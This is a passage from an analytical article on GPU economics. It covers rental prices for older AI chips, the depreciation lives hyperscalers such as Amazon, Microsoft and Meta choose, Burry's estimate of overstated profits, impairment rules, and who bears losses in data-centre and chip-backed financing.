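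Taalas is a more serious threat, because cheap inference chips would compete for the work that is supposed to support old GPUs. But Taalas gets its speed by building a particular model into the chip's circuits, so its customers can't load a better model when one comes out, as GPU owners can. Eight months after the interview, rival chips had not pushed GPU rental prices down. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November and reports weekly gains for the H100 and H200.

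Kedrosky also doubts that demand will keep growing as fast as the rise of agents suggests. He told Thompson that programmers are unrepresentative because writing code generates tests and still more code, while most office workers use AI to shorten text, such as turning a long report into a few bullet points. His warning against projecting programmers' usage onto everyone else is reasonable, though cheaper tokens may lead office workers to find heavier uses.

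His other premise about demand, that models were improving more slowly, has held up poorly. He cited a composite of benchmarks from Epoch AI, whose yearly gains he put at over 12% in 2022–23 and only 2 or 3% more recently. When Thompson mentioned METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete, Kedrosky called its benchmark "squishy". Thompson answered that most of the benchmarks he followed showed progress speeding up since the summer of 2025. By METR's measure, the best models could manage tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and that length has since grown many times over. A slowdown in progress is therefore no longer a good reason to expect less work for old chips, though better models don't guarantee that work.

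### Why a shortage cannot settle the argument

The H100's rent may have risen without the chip becoming any more useful, just as used cars rose in price in 2021 when a shortage of parts held back production of new ones. 정 attributes the rise in September to companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips and rented older ones instead. 星島日報 mentions tighter credit as another possible cause, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them.

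Low prices can mislead too. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that a snapshot of prices during a shortage or a glut can be wrong in either direction. Kshirsagar took his snapshot in December 2025, when he thought there were too many chips for rent, and within nine months the H100's rent had risen more than 50%.

Duprey notes that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older ones. Kedrosky thinks demand could fall sharply, because buyers order more chips than they need to keep their place in the queue. He suspects that Nvidia's order book is two or three times too large. If so, even a slowdown would lead to many cancellations, and owners who bought chips at shortage prices would have to recover what they paid from much lower rents.

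Until then, the rents of December 2025 are the best available evidence of how old chips fare when computing is plentiful. The A100 dates from 2020, and both it and the H100 still earned more than they cost to run, which is hard to reconcile with an economic life of two or three years. At $2.10 an hour, however, the owner in the example would clear about $10,300 a year and need almost four years to recover the $40,000 purchase price, provided that the rent never fell again.

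## What shorter lives would do to reported profits and borrowing

If AI chips stop earning money sooner than their owners assume, the owners are reporting too much profit today. The size of the overstatement depends on the accounting life each company has chosen, and the largest companies have all lengthened theirs since 2020.

### How the accounting lives grew

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet raised the useful life they use to depreciate servers from three years to four in 2020 and 2021. The table lists their later changes and Meta's latest one, with the first-year effect each company stated in its annual report.

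| Company | Effective | Server life | Pre-tax profit | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | 4 to 5 years | +$3.6bn | +$2.8bn |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | 4 to 6 years | +$3.7bn | +$3.0bn |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | 4 to 6 years | +$3.9bn | +$3.0bn |
| Amazon | January 2024 | 5 to 6 years | +$3.2bn | +$2.5bn |
| Meta | January 2025 | 5 to 5.5 years | +$2.9bn | +$2.6bn |
| Amazon | January 2025 | 6 to 5 years, some equipment | −$1.4bn | −$1.0bn |

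Oracle and CoreWeave have also moved to six-year useful lives. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes Microsoft as attributing its change to advances in technology and better software for running the equipment.

In January 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes for servers, while Meta lengthened its own estimate. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attributes the change to faster technological development, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". Critics cite the difference as proof that managers can pick whatever life suits them, but Steve Cooper, an accounting analyst, disagrees. In *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), he points out that a useful life is the period over which a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can reasonably give different answers for the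 same server. Amazon rents computing to customers who can ask for newer chips, while Meta mostly uses its computing itself.

The two companies' stated effects are not quite comparable. Amazon counted equipment it bought during 2025, and Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* shows the extra expense growing from $217 million in the first quarter to $392 million in the third. Meta counted only equipment already in service at the end of 2024, according to the filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The full benefit to Meta's 2025 profit was therefore more than $2.9 billion.

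### Moving profit from later years to earlier ones

If a company buys $100 billion of chips, its annual depreciation expense is $16.7 billion over six years or $33.3 billion over three. The total expense is the same, but the longer schedule raises profit by $16.7 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

A company that buys chips every year has several batches on its books at once, so the gap can last much longer. The table shows how much higher depreciation would be, in billions of dollars, on a three-year schedule than on a six-year one if the company buys $100 billion of chips in the first year.

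| Year | One purchase | Same purchase every year | Purchases grow 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| 3 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 66.5 |
| 4 | −16.7 | 33.3 | 69.8 |
| 5 | −16.7 | 16.7 | 74.1 |
| 6 | −16.7 | 0 | 79.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 103.5 |

If spending stays level, the gap in annual depreciation closes in year six, when both schedules charge $100 billion a year. By then the company on the six-year schedule has reported $150 billion more in total profit and carries its chips at $150 billion more on its balance sheet. If the chips last only three years, it will have to write off that $150 billion. If purchases keep growing, the gap keeps widening, and the company can keep reporting flattering profits until the growth stops.

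Depreciation is already rising quickly under current schedules. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, it rose from 11% of sales in the first quarter of 2024 to 15% a year later and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hudson Labs. AWS's operating margin was about 38% at both the start and end of that period, so other savings offset the increase.

More depreciation is coming, because companies don't depreciate equipment until they put it into service. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets waiting to enter service, according to filing data on edgar.tools (2026). Meta had $50.5 billion under construction, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*.

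When a company decides its chips won't last as long as it thought, it applies the shorter life from then on and does not correct its past profits. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that US rules treat the shorter life as a new estimate. If the owner in the $100 billion example charges $16.7 billion in each of two years and then concludes that the chips have only one year left, it must charge the remaining $66.7 billion in that year.

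Cooper thinks the prospect of such a charge gives managers a reason to be realistic about how long equipment will last. He notes that when Amazon shortened the useful lives it assumed for its equipment, it also took about $920 million in charges for hardware it decided to retire early. The incentive seems weaker to me than it does to Cooper, because the benefit of assuming longer lives comes years before the charge and, as he says, companies may leave disposal losses out of the adjusted profits they show investors.

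### Burry's $176 billion

The best-known estimate of the overstatement comes from Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against US mortgages is the subject of *The Big Short*. In November 2025 he estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He assumed that chips last two to three years, while the companies depreciate them over four to six, and he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

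Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that matches how long they have seen the chips last and how heavily they use them. Nvidia sells the chips, and Burry is disputing those same schedules, so the reply is only as credible as the support it gets from the companies' records. Retirement dates and rents for older chips mostly support it.

The weak part of Burry's estimate is the asset life he assumes, but if that assumption were right, his total would now look low. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that about two thirds of its capital spending that quarter went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. Applying that share to the roughly $700 billion a year that the biggest investors spend on AI gives about $470 billion a year for short-lived assets. When purchases grow 30% a year, depreciating them over three years instead of six raises the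 annual charge by about 21% of the latest year's purchases, or $100 billion.

Kedrosky did not produce the $176 billion figure that often appears next to his name. When he mentioned Burry to Krugman, he said only that what is going on is "somewhat misunderstood" and gave no estimate of overstated earnings. He then talked about chips failing under heat, so he probably meant that people blame chips' short lives too much on obsolescence.

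Reported profits can be misleading even when a company assumes the right lifespan for its chips. Zeoli argues that hyperscalers' margins look better than they should because a GPU earns most of its money early, while the companies charge the same depreciation every year. In the earlier example of a $40,000 chip whose rent falls 25% a year, the first year brings in 42% of the chip's lifetime earnings after running costs, but a six-year schedule charges only 17% of its price to that year. US rules allow companies to charge more in the early years, but the hyperscalers generally don't.

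Cooper also objects that US rules let a company depreciate an asset as a single unit even when its parts wear out at different speeds. Suppose $60 of a $100 installation lasts four years and the other $40 lasts ten. Depreciating the parts separately gives an annual expense of $19 for the first four years, compared with $15.60 if the company uses their average life of 6.4 years.

Resale value reduces the expense of replacing chips early. If a company buys a chip for $40,000 and sells it for $16,000 after three years, the chip has lost $24,000 in value, or $8,000 a year. Keeping the chip for six years until it is worthless costs about $6,700 a year. Replacing chips every three years instead of six therefore doubles the proper annual expense only if the old chips are worth nothing, which could happen in a glut.

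### Three questions about the same chip

In his November analysis, the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal separates three questions that people in this debate conflate: whether companies spread the cost over too many years, whether they spend enough to keep up, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Evidence that a chip still works after six years helps answer the first question but does little to answer the other two.

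Rajgopal estimated Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider could learn. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent computing to outsiders and has said more than its rivals about how many chips it owns. He wants companies to publish enough for investors to test each question separately.

Meta's balance sheet allows a rough estimate of how shorter asset lives would affect profits. Its servers and network equipment had cost $98 billion by the end of 2025. Depreciation on that amount would be $17.8 billion a year over 5.5 years, or $32.7 billion a year over three. The difference of $14.9 billion is about a fifth of the $69.4 billion in operating income that Meta (2025) reported for 2024. This is an upper limit, because the oldest machines would already be fully depreciated on a three-year schedule.

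Rajgopal's second question concerns cash, where a short chip life does lasting damage. Maintaining a $300 billion fleet costs $100 billion a year if chips last three years and $50 billion if they last six. A company can't change that cost by choosing a different depreciation schedule, though cheaper computing could reduce it if the company isn't racing its rivals.

Amazon's cash flow, for example, leaves little room for replacing equipment sooner. Its operations brought in $161.4 billion of cash in the year to June 2026, but it had a free cash outflow of $7.6 billion after capital spending, according to Amazon (2026). Much of that spending pays for expansion, which Amazon could cut, but outsiders can't tell how much because companies don't disclose what share of their purchases replaces old equipment.

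The third question can have a different answer from the first. The $40,000 chip whose rent holds for a second year and then falls 25% a year earns $43,526 over five years, so its owner reports a profit of about $3,500. At a 10% cost of capital, however, those earnings were worth only about $35,000 on the day the owner bought the chip, so the purchase would have been a mistake even though the accounts would be correct.

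### When the rules require a write-down

A company can keep chips on its books for far more than anyone would pay for them. Rajgopal explains that under US rules, it must write equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment is less than book value. The company does not discount that cash for the time value of money. If the expected cash falls short, the company cuts the book value to fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay.

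Under US accounting rules, a small drop in expected cash can trigger a large loss. Chips with a book value of $100 billion that are expected to bring in $101 billion need no write-down, even if a buyer would pay only $85 billion. If expected cash slips to $99 billion, the company may have to book a loss of more than $15 billion at once. International rules discount the future cash, so a company using them would record a loss sooner.

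Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, which makes failure less likely. After two years on a six-year schedule, the $40,000 chip has a book value of about $26,700. If its rent has been falling 25% a year, it will earn only about $9,700 more. The chip would fail badly if tested alone, but it could pass for years if tested with the rest of a profitable cloud business. The absence of write-downs at a hyperscaler is therefore weak evidence that its chips are worth their book value. A smaller company that owns little except GPUs has less other income to help them pass.

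### Who takes the loss on borrowed money

Kedrosky worries that lenders have stopped looking at what is inside the data center. In the usual arrangement, as he described it to Krugman, an outside investor puts money into a special purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project, and the technology company contributes the technology. The vehicle then issues securities that pay a steady income. Buyers trust these securities because Google or Meta will make the payments, so he thinks investors keep funding new data centers whether or not anyone needs them.

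Kedrosky added that some contracts make a tenant who leaves early pay roughly the present value of the remaining rent. Private lenders have said they don't mind this, since they get their money back sooner and can lend it again. He calls this a perverse incentive "to make bad loans". But a loan that Google must repay is a good one for the lender. The tenant made the bad investment, and its shareholders pay for a building they no longer want.

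Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana fits part of Kedrosky's account. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and those funds own 80% of it. The venture is to spend about $27 billion on buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. Meta also guarantees part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation, so it may owe the venture a capped payment if it leaves.

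Investors in Hyperion are relying on Meta's credit, as Kedrosky says. But their $27 billion pays for the building, and Meta buys the chips itself. If the chips last three years instead of six, Meta takes the first loss. The investors' risk is that Meta decides not to install new ones. Because Meta can leave after four years, it can also press for lower rent at each renewal, and the cap on its guarantee limits how much of any resulting loss the investors can recover.

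The note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) in Meta's quarterly filing lists about $183 billion of leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun at the end of March 2026. The leases have terms of up to 30 years, and none of the $183 billion was yet a lease liability on Meta's balance sheet.

The assumed life of a building can change how much a company appears to spend. In July, Microsoft raised the life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. It expected almost no effect on profit, but said that more of its future leases would count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capital expenditure. US rules generally treat a lease as a form of purchase if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and companies often use 75% as the threshold. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of the life of one expected to last 25.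 Microsoft's reported capital spending can therefore fall without any change in what it builds or owes.

Chip life matters most to lenders when the chips are the collateral. CoreWeave and similar companies have borrowed this way. If the owner of the $40,000 chip borrows $32,000 at 9% and repays it over five years, the payments are about $8,200 a year. If the rent falls 25% a year from the start, the chip earns less than the payment by year three, when the owner still owes about $20,800. Even an owner who had saved all the earlier surplus would run out of money in year four. If the rent holds for one more year before it starts to fall, that owner can repay the whole loan with about $2,400 left over.
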